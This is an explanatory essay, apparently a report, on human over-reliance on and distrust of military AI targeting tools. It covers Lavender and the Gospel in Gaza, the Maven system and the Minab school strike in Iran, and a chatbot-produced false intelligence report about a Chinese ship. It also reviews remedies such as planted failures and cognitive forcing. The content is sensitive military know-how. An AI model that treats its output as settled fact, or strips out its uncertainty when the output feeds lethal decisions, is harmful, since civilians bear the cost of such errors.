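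Other people often understood the situation better than the crew that fired. The officers on the Sides judged Flight 655 non-hostile, and the Truman's approach controllers were already in contact with the jet that the Gettysburg shot down. The Patriot battery's headquarters might have helped it recognise the Tornado. In each case, their information could have corrected the crew's mistake, but the person deciding did not receive it in time or was not persuaded by it.

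These inquiries can't show how often trusting a machine leads to disaster. They follow shootings that went wrong, and few people investigate a crew who trusted the display and hit a real missile. Patriot crews presumably also trusted their software when they engaged the nine Iraqi missiles, and were right to. If every crew follows the machine, every inquiry into a wrongful shot will find a crew who followed it, whether the machine is wrong one time in ten or one time in 10,000.

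Cases where crews rightly doubt a machine can also go unreported. Petrov became famous because the warning concerned nuclear war, and even his story took years to come out. An operator who decides that a track is an airliner and lets it pass may leave only a log entry. Researchers would need records of these decisions, as well as of the disasters, to find out whether crews trust their equipment too much. For example, the Gettysburg's crew tracked a third friendly aircraft that night and held fire, and the reason would be as useful to know as why they fired at the other two.

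## What do the Gaza and Iran campaigns show about AI-assisted targeting?

Neither Israel nor the United States has published a record of who approved which target in the Gaza and Iran campaigns, how long the approval took or what the software displayed. The Gettysburg's investigators, by contrast, had logbooks, radar tracks and radio calls. Most of what outsiders know about the two campaigns comes from officers and officials who spoke anonymously, and the militaries and a software company dispute parts of it. An officer who approved a bad strike and the company that sold the software each have a reason to blame the other.

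### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged the Gospel, a program that helps it produce targets quickly. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while another program, Lavender, reportedly recommends people to attack. The main source on Lavender is Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

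According to these officers, Lavender learned what known militants had in common, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army checked several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then gave them broad permission to use its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking whether the target was a man.

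The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Parts of the two accounts could both be true, since an army's written rules can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. But the accounts contradict each other on what the software does, because a program that scores people on how likely they are to be militants is more than a database.

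The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that after the army had used up its existing list of targets, the Gospel helped it find new ones. People familiar with the army's practices told the paper that the army had reduced the amount of human intelligence needed to back up a Lavender prediction, and that some soldiers had used predictions without any human intelligence to support them. The military replied that its AI tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

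### Did the officers trust Lavender too much?

Even if the officers' trust in Lavender had matched its accuracy, the results could still have been terrible. If Lavender was right nine times in ten across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, however much the officers trusted it. Somebody senior had to decide that this was acceptable.

The reported check could catch only some mistakes. An officer who checked the target's sex would notice if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. Telling officers to be more sceptical of Lavender wouldn't help much if the procedure gave them nothing else to check.

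Commanders also reportedly changed what the list contained. Abraham's sources said that the number of names depended on the threshold the army set for counting someone as a militant, and that on days with few targets it attacked people with lower scores. This could mislead an officer who approves the names. Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 90% correct, so 100 are wrong. Commanders then lower the threshold, which adds 500 names, 200 of them wrong. The whole list is now 80% correct, but the new names are only 60% correct. An officer who isn't told will keep approving the new names as if 90% were correct.

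He would not have seen the problem in the hand-checked sample. If the army checked 300 names and found 270 correct, its estimate of 90% accuracy would have a margin of error of just 3 percentage points or so. But that estimate would apply only to names chosen in the same way, at the same threshold.

Judging by the published accounts, the fault lies more with the commanders who set the thresholds and the rules of evidence than with the officers' trust. But those accounts come from the officers, who may have described the rules as stricter than they were. The Israeli personnel in Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky's experiments were more cautious about intelligence from machines than about intelligence from humans. The officers in Gaza may have had similar doubts and approved the names anyway because they were permitted to and had a long queue to get through.

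An approval log could help separate these explanations. If officers rejected more names after the threshold dropped, they had noticed the change and were still using their judgement. If they rejected the same share and still spent 20 seconds on each name, they probably hadn't noticed, or didn't think it was their job to object.

### What Maven did in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to a Reuters report cited in Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and automatically identifies possible targets such as military vehicles, buildings and weapons stores. Soldiers still approve the use of weapons.

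The most detailed account of how Maven was used is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, also published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and more than two dozen other people, all unnamed. They say Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. It sits between the raw intelligence and the later stages of review, in which targeting staff, lawyers and commanders assess each target.

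In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and work out how each one served the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes, according to the officials. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time.

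These figures don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Software that prepares a list in minutes could leave reviewers more time for each target, unless commanders use the time saved to add more targets. The officials say the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, so reviewers probably did not get the extra time.

The role of chatbots is even less clear. Two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in the attack, but the Pentagon had not said how (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). In CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites sources who said that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Neither report connects Claude to a particular strike.

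### How a school stayed on the target list

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the American military still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report relayed in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

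The site had changed long before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 and 2016, and the Los Angeles Times article describes later ones.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base are part of one compound |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
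| 2017 | Work on the dividing walls and entrances appears complete |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices changes to the site and writes a note |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility |

The analyst wrote the note in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to the Los Angeles Times article. That article says only that the analyst recorded remarks about modifications, but the full title of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to "a note saying one was a school". A reviewer would almost certainly have stopped the strike after reading "school", but might still have approved it after reading only a remark such as "new wall on east side".

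The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that a separate surveillance tool also detected the changes but that its findings never reached the database. This may be another description of the 2019 note or a second missed opportunity.

Perhaps nobody misread an image. If the database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven could combine that record correctly with its other data and still recommend a school as a target. Several reviewers could then agree on the target because they all relied on the same outdated entry.

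A new review of the site might have helped, but the Pentagon had cut the staff who specialised in checking for civilians. According to the officials, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the civilian-harm units and reduced several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

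The officials don't claim that a review would have saved the school. A civilian-harm specialist maps who lives and works around a target, and might have noticed a football pitch, but she might also have worked from the same database. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, a shortage of people skilled at checking targets began well before Maven became central to American operations.

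The number of targets also made at least one mistake likely. If one record in 1,000 was dangerously out of date and nobody checked, the chance of at least one such target among 1,000 would be about 63%. If the rate was one in 200, there would be about five such targets. Nobody has published the real rate, and outsiders can't estimate it from the Minab strike alone because they don't know how many of the other targets were also wrong.

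### Did staff trust Maven, or did commanders ignore warnings?

Early reports blamed people rather than AI for the strike on a school in Iran. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gave "expediency" as the reason, because commanders were rushing to supply targets. In September, however, officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven.

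| Claim | Who made it | What it implies about trust |
|---|---|---|
| Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence | Unnamed officials in the Los Angeles Times article | Staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound |
| Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Unnamed sources in Cohen | Commanders had a warning and put speed first |
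| Humans were to blame, and AI was not | Unnamed sources in Albergotti | Depends on which mistake the humans made |
| There is no evidence that the software was at fault | A Palantir spokesperson in the Los Angeles Times article | Says nothing about what staff expected |

If staff expected a warning that Maven was never designed to give, they made an omission error, as the gunner does when she takes an empty screen to mean an empty tree line. But if commanders saw a correct warning and overrode it, they did not rely too much on the software. On CNN's account, this was not algorithm aversion either, because they overrode the warning to save time rather than because it came from a machine.

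A commander could have overridden a correct warning, and a reviewer could then have trusted the target because no warning appeared. The New Arab says the alerts were in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which it does not identify as Maven. If a commander dismissed an alert on that platform and the target then went into Maven without it, a reviewer who opened the target there would see no warning and might assume that somebody had checked the data.

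If the platform was part of Maven, the staff's expectation was more reasonable than it sounds, because the software did flag old data. Whoever dismissed the flags would then be mostly responsible for the mistake.

The number of warnings would matter too. If 800 of 1,000 records carried a warning that nobody had verified them recently, and only ten of those sites had changed in a way that mattered, one warning in 80 would point to a dangerous mistake. Commanders could easily have come to dismiss the warnings. That would make the decision to bypass them easier to understand, but bypassing them would still be unsafe because all ten dangerous records would go through.

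Headlines blaming humans and headlines blaming over-reliance on AI also contradict each other less than they seem to, because trusting software to do a job it does not do is a human error. Albergotti's sources could be right that no AI program mistook the school for a base, and Bloomberg's sources could also be right that staff expected too much of Maven.

Palantir's reply does not rule this out. Its spokesperson said that supplying sound data and finding faults in the intelligence were not Palantir's job, which addresses the company's duties but not the officials' account of what staff believed. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contracts describe them. The officials did not know why staff had expected Maven to flag stale data.

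One possible reason is that Maven looked complete. An analyst who sees dozens of sources combined on one screen may assume that the software has compared them with one another. Another possible reason is that a civilian-harm team used to ask questions about the site, and when it stopped, people assumed something else was doing the job. Both are guesses that interviews with the staff could test.

A record of who dismissed each alert, when, and what reason they gave would show whether commanders made a deliberate choice, and a record of what appeared on the reviewers' screens would show whether the reviewers ever had a chance to see the warning. The Pentagon presumably has at least some of this information, but outsiders have had to infer it from what a few officials chose to mention.

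### What Palantir changed after the strike

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

Maven now does some of what staff had reportedly expected of it. The absence of a warning should therefore be more informative than before, but nobody has published how many outdated records Maven misses. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are based on outdated records, and that human reviewers working alone catch half of them.

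| Outdated records caught by the new check | Missed if reviewers still catch half of the rest | Missed if reviewers stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| 5 of 20 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 15 of 20 | 2.5 | 5 |

Suppose 20 records are outdated and reviewers alone would catch ten. If reviewers stop looking because Maven now checks for old data, the result is still better than before if the check catches 15. If it catches only five, 15 outdated records get through instead of ten. The new functions could therefore make targeting worse if staff hear that Maven checks for old data but not how well it does so.

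The new check also can't find information that Maven doesn't hold. If the 2019 note is still in an unconnected system, Maven can compare all its records without finding the word "school". It might flag that the entry is 13 years old or, if someone supplies a recent image, that the image shows a playground.

### The death toll and the unpublished inquiry

The death tolls conflict. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165 in all. Iranian sources do not agree with one another:

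- Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN, reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.
- Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175 dead, and says 26 female teachers were killed.
- Iran's Press TV, as relayed in Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), gives 168 dead in all, including 123 children aged 7 to 12.

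The figure 168 appears once as the number of children and once as the total, so someone may have confused the two. Sputnik is Russian state media, but its figure for children matches the minimum Bloomberg gives.

American responsibility is better established than the toll, though the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, ARY News described a preliminary finding, which the Pentagon had not announced, as the Pentagon's acceptance of responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

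In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission examined the Minab strike and one in Lamerd that killed 22 people. It said the failure to verify that the school was a military target went beyond negligence. The finding, which is not binding, concerns what the United States could have checked, so it would apply whether staff trusted Maven too much or never thought about it.

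The Pentagon's own investigator submitted a first report in April. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. By late November, after the elections, there was still no known release.

The secrecy may have affected later strikes. Cohen reports that Central Command restricted access to the investigators' interviews with the people involved, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid repeating the mistake. The military also had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.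 Either way, a targeting officer who approved strikes in April may have known only what the press had reported about what went wrong at Minab.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another error during the war with Iran began with a chatbot but did not lead to a strike. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that it was wrong.

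An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, the source of the intelligence about the manifest, responded to CNN's questions. The published accounts also don't say what the analyst asked, whether the chatbot expressed any doubt, or whether the analyst checked the answer against the manifest.

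Without those details, it is hard to tell what kind of mistake the analyst made. If the manifest listed an ordinary industrial part and the chatbot misidentified it as a centrifuge component, the analyst could have caught the error by reading the manifest, and accepting the answer would be automation bias. If the manifest contained only a product code that the analyst couldn't interpret, there was little to check the answer against, and the mistake was reporting it as a finding without verification. The analyst may also have doubted the answer but reported it because missing a nuclear shipment seemed worse than raising a false alarm.

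Real shipments of this kind are also so rare that, as with alerts on the quiet road, most of the chatbot's reports of one could be false even if it was nearly always right about harmless cargoes. An analyst who had used it for months without a problem could easily put too much trust in a report of such a shipment, and a mistake there might start a war.

The analyst knew that a chatbot had produced the answer, but the published accounts don't show that the officers who read the report knew. If they didn't, they trusted the report because of its familiar format, not because they gave a machine too much weight. That format normally meant that a trained person had judged the sources, but here software had supplied both the conclusion and the format.

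Intelligence experts told CNN that American agencies use different AI tools under different safety standards and have no common standard for verifying the tools' output, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Someone reading an intelligence report from another command therefore can't assume it has passed the same checks as their own command's reports.

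Officials caught the error only after aircraft had taken off. The accounts don't say what made them look again. If it was the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship, they might not have rechecked a report about a warehouse, which would have seemed less likely to start a war.

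## What keeps an operator's trust in line with the system's accuracy?

Officials rechecked the report on the Chinese ship in time, but one case doesn't show whether a command usually questions its software at the right moments. To learn that, an army has to compare what the software advised, what people decided and what was really there, over many cases. Without that comparison, it also can't tell whether a remedy for misplaced trust has worked.

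### What a trust questionnaire misses

To measure trust, researchers often start with a questionnaire. In a widely used one, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, people use a seven-point scale to rate 12 statements about a system, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system." A gunner can fill it in within minutes, and researchers don't have to check which of the software's boxes were right.

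But the resulting score doesn't measure the software's accuracy, so an average of 6 out of 7 could be about right for excellent software or far too high for poor software.

Trust questionnaires can also miss large differences in behaviour. In the drone-network experiment, Nguyen and colleagues measured almost the same trust in the chatbot (4.23) as in the dashboard (4.20), yet people using the chatbot abandoned correct answers more often when the software was wrong.

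Questionnaires are more useful than logs for finding out why people behave as they do. If a crew keeps switching the software off, a log shows only that it was off. The crew's answers may show that they find the boxes distracting rather than wrong.

### Two rates from a log of 200 decisions

Suppose the gunner judges 200 recorded scenes in a classroom. For each one she answers "hostile" or "not hostile", sees the system's answer, and then gives a final answer. The instructors know what was in every scene. With invented numbers, her log might look like this:

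| Her first answer | System's answer | Scenes | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

In 120 scenes she and the system agreed from the start, so those scenes say little about how she uses advice. The other 80 give two rates:

moves from wrong to right on good advice = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

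keeps a right answer against bad advice = 18 ÷ 30 = 60%

Raees and Papangelis call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. A trainer who looks at only one of the two could therefore give full marks to a gunner who accepts or ignores all advice without judging it.

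With the system's help, this gunner gets 168 final answers right, more than the 140 she gets alone or the 160 the system gets alone.

Her final answer goes against the system in 28 scenes, an override rate of 14%. A second gunner with the same first answers and the same override rate could do much worse:

| | First gunner | Second gunner |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 28 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
| Moved from wrong to right on good advice | 40 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
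| Kept a right answer against bad advice | 18 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Final answers that were right | 168 | 144 |

The second gunner mostly overrides the system when it is right. She would have done better to accept everything.

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a headquarters' staff overrode four of the software's 200 recommendations, or 2%. If the software was wrong four times, they may have caught every error, but if it was wrong 40 times, they missed at least 36. The 2% rate therefore doesn't prove that the staff are rubber-stamping recommendations, as a critic might claim, or that the software is good, as a commander might.

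The gunner's 60% comes from only 30 scenes, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. More accurate software makes the rate harder to estimate because it makes fewer errors. If the software is wrong once in 100 scenes and she is right by herself 70% of the time, she would need to judge about 4,300 scenes to produce 30 cases in which she was right and it was wrong. To get an estimate in a reasonable time, trainers have to add some wrong outputs on purpose.

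They also need a first answer from the operator, and in the field she often doesn't have one. The log has to count the software's silence as an answer of "not hostile", because a log of only the scenes in which the software drew a box can't show omission errors.

### Practice with planted failures

Trainers can also add wrong outputs to exercises. Gunners who follow a wrong box and then see what was really there learn what a failure looks like. If they have only been told that the software can fail, they still expect the next box to be right, because all the previous ones were.

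In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced the risk of following a false diagnosis but did not remove it.

The result fits the older experiment, in which people stayed attentive only when the software's reliability varied. It also suggests that a lecture on automation bias lacks this experience of changing reliability. Immediate feedback may matter too, since feedback and a bonus together helped people solving puzzles in Shaw and Nave's study reject wrong advice.

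Airport security services already do something similar during real screening. They insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. An army could hardly do this in combat, because a planted threat might get a real person shot, and a gunner who knew about the practice might dismiss a real threat as a test.

Even in exercises, planted errors can lead a gunner to overestimate how often the software fails. If the software mislabels one object in 1,000 but trainers plant an error in one of every 50 labels, she would see errors about 20 times as often as the software makes them. She might later hesitate over a correct warning. Trainers can limit this effect by telling her the real error rate and planting only the kinds of mistake the software actually makes.

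### Recording one's own judgement first

If an operator writes down her own answer before seeing the system's, the system's answer can't influence hers. Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few interventions that improved appropriate reliance.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), with 199 members of the public. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an army that chooses displays by crew preference may reject the most effective ones.

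Results were less encouraging in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Surprisingly, the extra step did not slow them down.

People may have become attached to the answer they had written down. A radiologist who types "no fracture" before seeing good advice has to contradict herself to accept it.

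In the experiment with West Point cadets, everyone who received advice also answered first, so the experiment can't show what effect answering first had.

A targeting program could hide its score until the analyst has looked at the image and typed what he thinks the building is. If that adds two minutes to each nomination, 1,000 nominations would take about 33 more hours of work. The method suits an analyst better than a gunner, because a crew with an incoming missile on the display has no time for it.

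### Showing uncertainty and the age of data

A single reliability figure shows how much to trust the system on average, but an operator deciding about a particular box needs to know whether that box is correct.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half saw its confidence updated as they flew. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

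This evidence is stronger than most because the participants were professionals in a realistic cockpit. But Raees and Papangelis put displays of the AI's uncertainty under "no effect", based on one study. The pilots may have had an advantage because they could soon see from the aircraft's response whether they had acted correctly.

A displayed score can also do harm if it is wrong. The combine harvester labelled "tank, 0.94" would look more convincing with the number than without it. An operator may also easily dismiss a correct detection with a score of 0.5, even when half of such detections are real and the area is dangerous.

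Bryant and Smith's experiment with the delayed map suggests that a warning in words is not enough when data is old. A display could instead draw a circle around each dot to show how far the man might have walked since the last update, with a radius of 15 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The gunner would then see that a man without a dot may still be a friend.

Such circles need testing before anybody relies on them. After a few minutes they would cover the whole map and hide other things, and crews might ask for a button to turn them off. The closest evidence in their favour comes from the experiment with the dimming graphic on an identification aid.

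### Letting the system abstain

Software can also withhold an answer when its evidence is weak. In the earlier invented test, it labeled 695 of 1,000 boxes correctly, or about 70%. If it gave no label to the 200 boxes that scored 0.5, it would get 595 of the remaining 800 right, or about 74%. The gunner would have to identify the other 200 objects herself, without a label to influence her.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of this in breast-cancer screening. Their method learns from past cases when to accept an AI's reading and when to pass the case to clinicians. Compared with the usual British practice of two readers, it produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures come from old records and would hold only if clinicians read the difficult cases as well as they did before, even when they saw little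 else.

What the software shows when it abstains also affects how well people judge. Bondi and colleagues, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), asked people to judge wildlife pictures that an AI had passed on to them. People were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it would have answered. A display that shows "unsure, probably tank" may therefore lose some of the benefit of deferring to the operator.

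When the software abstains, it should still mark the spot on the gunner's screen, without a class, so that she doesn't mistake the abstention for an empty tree line. Too many unlabelled marks would leave her doing most of the identification herself again, and an enemy who learned how to trigger them could keep her busy. Software that used the usual score to decide when to abstain would also fail to abstain on the harvester.

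### A second source with its own data

A second source helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. An analyst who doubts that a photograph shows a rocket launcher could ask for a new drone flight, which might show a grain lorry or an empty yard. Petrov had such a second source in the ground radar.

People don't always use a second opinion well, however. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), laypeople who always received a second opinion followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected more correct advice, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. When participants could choose whether to ask for a person's opinion, they followed less wrong advice in some cases without rejecting more correct advice.

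This suggests letting the analyst order a new picture when he has a reason to doubt the old one. A rule that every target needs two sources is easier to enforce, but staff under pressure could satisfy it with two records from the same photograph. New pictures require drones and take hours, and a real launcher may leave while the drone is on its way.

### Limits on approvals per person

All these remedies work only if the operator has time to use them. If each check takes half an hour, an operator can complete 24 in a 12-hour shift. Limiting approvals to that number would force a commander who wants 1,000 targets a day to find more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

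In a 2015 pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read scans without AI, at their normal speed and at twice that speed. They missed something major in 10% of scans at normal speed and 26.6% at double speed. An increase is unsurprising, but its exact size is uncertain because the study had only five readers.

A limit on the number of approvals is easy to get around. A reviewer could rush through 24 targets in an hour and spend the rest of the shift on other work, so the rule also needs a minimum review time for each target. Even then, he could leave a file open without reading it. Commanders would also need an exception for urgent targets, such as an enemy who is about to fire, and would have to avoid using it for targets that can wait.

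The limit may help mainly by making a shortage of reviewers visible. Without a limit, unchecked targets look the same in the statistics as checked ones.

### Retesting after each update

An update can make software more accurate and the crew less accurate. Bansal and colleagues showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), where people had learned when to trust an AI and then received a better version with different mistakes. An invented example shows how it happens:

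| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors in 100 scenes | 10, all at dusk | 5, all in daylight |
| Errors the gunner catches | 8, because she checks at dusk | 0, because she trusts it in daylight |
| Scenes the crew gets wrong | 2 | 5 |

The usual acceptance test would show that the new version makes half as many errors. To protect the crew, testers should also run both versions on the same recordings and list the scenes that only the old version gets right. The gunner can then practise on those scenes before she uses the new version in the field.

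This takes time, and delaying an update carries its own risk. If the enemy has started to paint its lorries in a way that fools the old version, crews may be safer with a half-tested new one. Someone has to decide deliberately which version to use and tell the crews.

### When less over-reliance means more distrust

Several of these remedies reduced agreement with good advice along with agreement with bad advice. The gunner's log shows why that can be a poor trade. In the 80 scenes where she and the system disagreed at first, it was right 50 times. Suppose a stern briefing makes her half as likely to change her answer:

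| | Before the briefing | After the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from wrong to right on good advice | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Kept a right answer against bad advice | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Final answers that were right | 168 | 154 |

The briefing prevents six errors of over-reliance but causes 20 of unwarranted distrust. It is still worth giving if each error it prevents is more than about 3.3 times as bad as each one it causes. That may be true when the operator is deciding whether to shoot a man holding a rake, but probably not when a missile is approaching.

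A good remedy has to help the operator tell right advice from wrong. If she kept her 40 corrections and also resisted bad advice in 24 scenes, she would get 174 scenes right. Warnings and delays mostly make people more reluctant to follow the machine, while a fresh picture or an accurate confidence score helps them distinguish good advice from bad. An explanation can also help them do this, but only if they can check it.

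A trainer who measures only how often soldiers accept wrong outputs will therefore overrate the stern briefing. A trainer who teaches soldiers to "trust the system" will likewise overrate that lesson if the only errors counted are missed threats.

None of the experiments on these remedies used soldiers as participants. The closest is the Israeli research on added detail, but it measured military personnel's willingness to strike, not whether they were right. An army would probably do well to start with planted failures, because it can add them to exercises it already runs, and they also produce the log it needs to judge the other remedies.

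### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including crewed ones. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that a weapon system's performance and reliability be demonstrated under realistic conditions.

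The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't define an appropriate level. The vagueness is of some use, since a missile-defence crew and an analyst who has a day to decide need different rules. But 20 seconds per target could then count as appropriate if nobody senior objects.

The directive also calls for new tests after changes to a system, to make sure critical safety features still work. A version that passes could still make new mistakes in daylight. Because the directive is about weapon systems, it applies more clearly to a gun turret than to a program that only proposes targets.

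In May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran. His examples, such as hunting for mines and intercepting hypersonic missiles, suggest that he wants more room for automation at least as much as better checks. The 2023 text was apparently still in force in early December.

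The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has also discussed draft wording that would require states to take measures to reduce automation bias in operators. The group deals with weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so such a text would mostly not cover software that leaves the decision to a person, even if that person always agrees with the software.

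None of these documents sets a figure for reliance or gives a way to measure it. A state could satisfy the declaration's wording with an hour-long slide presentation on automation bias. The training that Skitka and her colleagues tested suggests this would do little to reduce omission errors. A stricter rule could require armies to report both rates from the gunner's log for each system, along with the number of cases used to calculate them.

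### Who would carry the rules out

At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or a company that makes the software. The hearing is therefore a better guide to the critics' worries than to what the military already does about them.

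A month later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's programme for "responsible AI". According to the report, the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. A central office issues guidance, and the military services and agencies have to carry it out. The Pentagon says the programme is meant to build trust in order to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption.

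Overcoming hesitancy is an odd goal if the aim is calibrated trust. Hesitancy is sometimes correct, so a programme that overcame it could make reliance worse. The programme includes testing and monitoring, which would help soldiers know when to hesitate. But under a new strategy from January 2026, the department is to move faster and become an "AI first" force.

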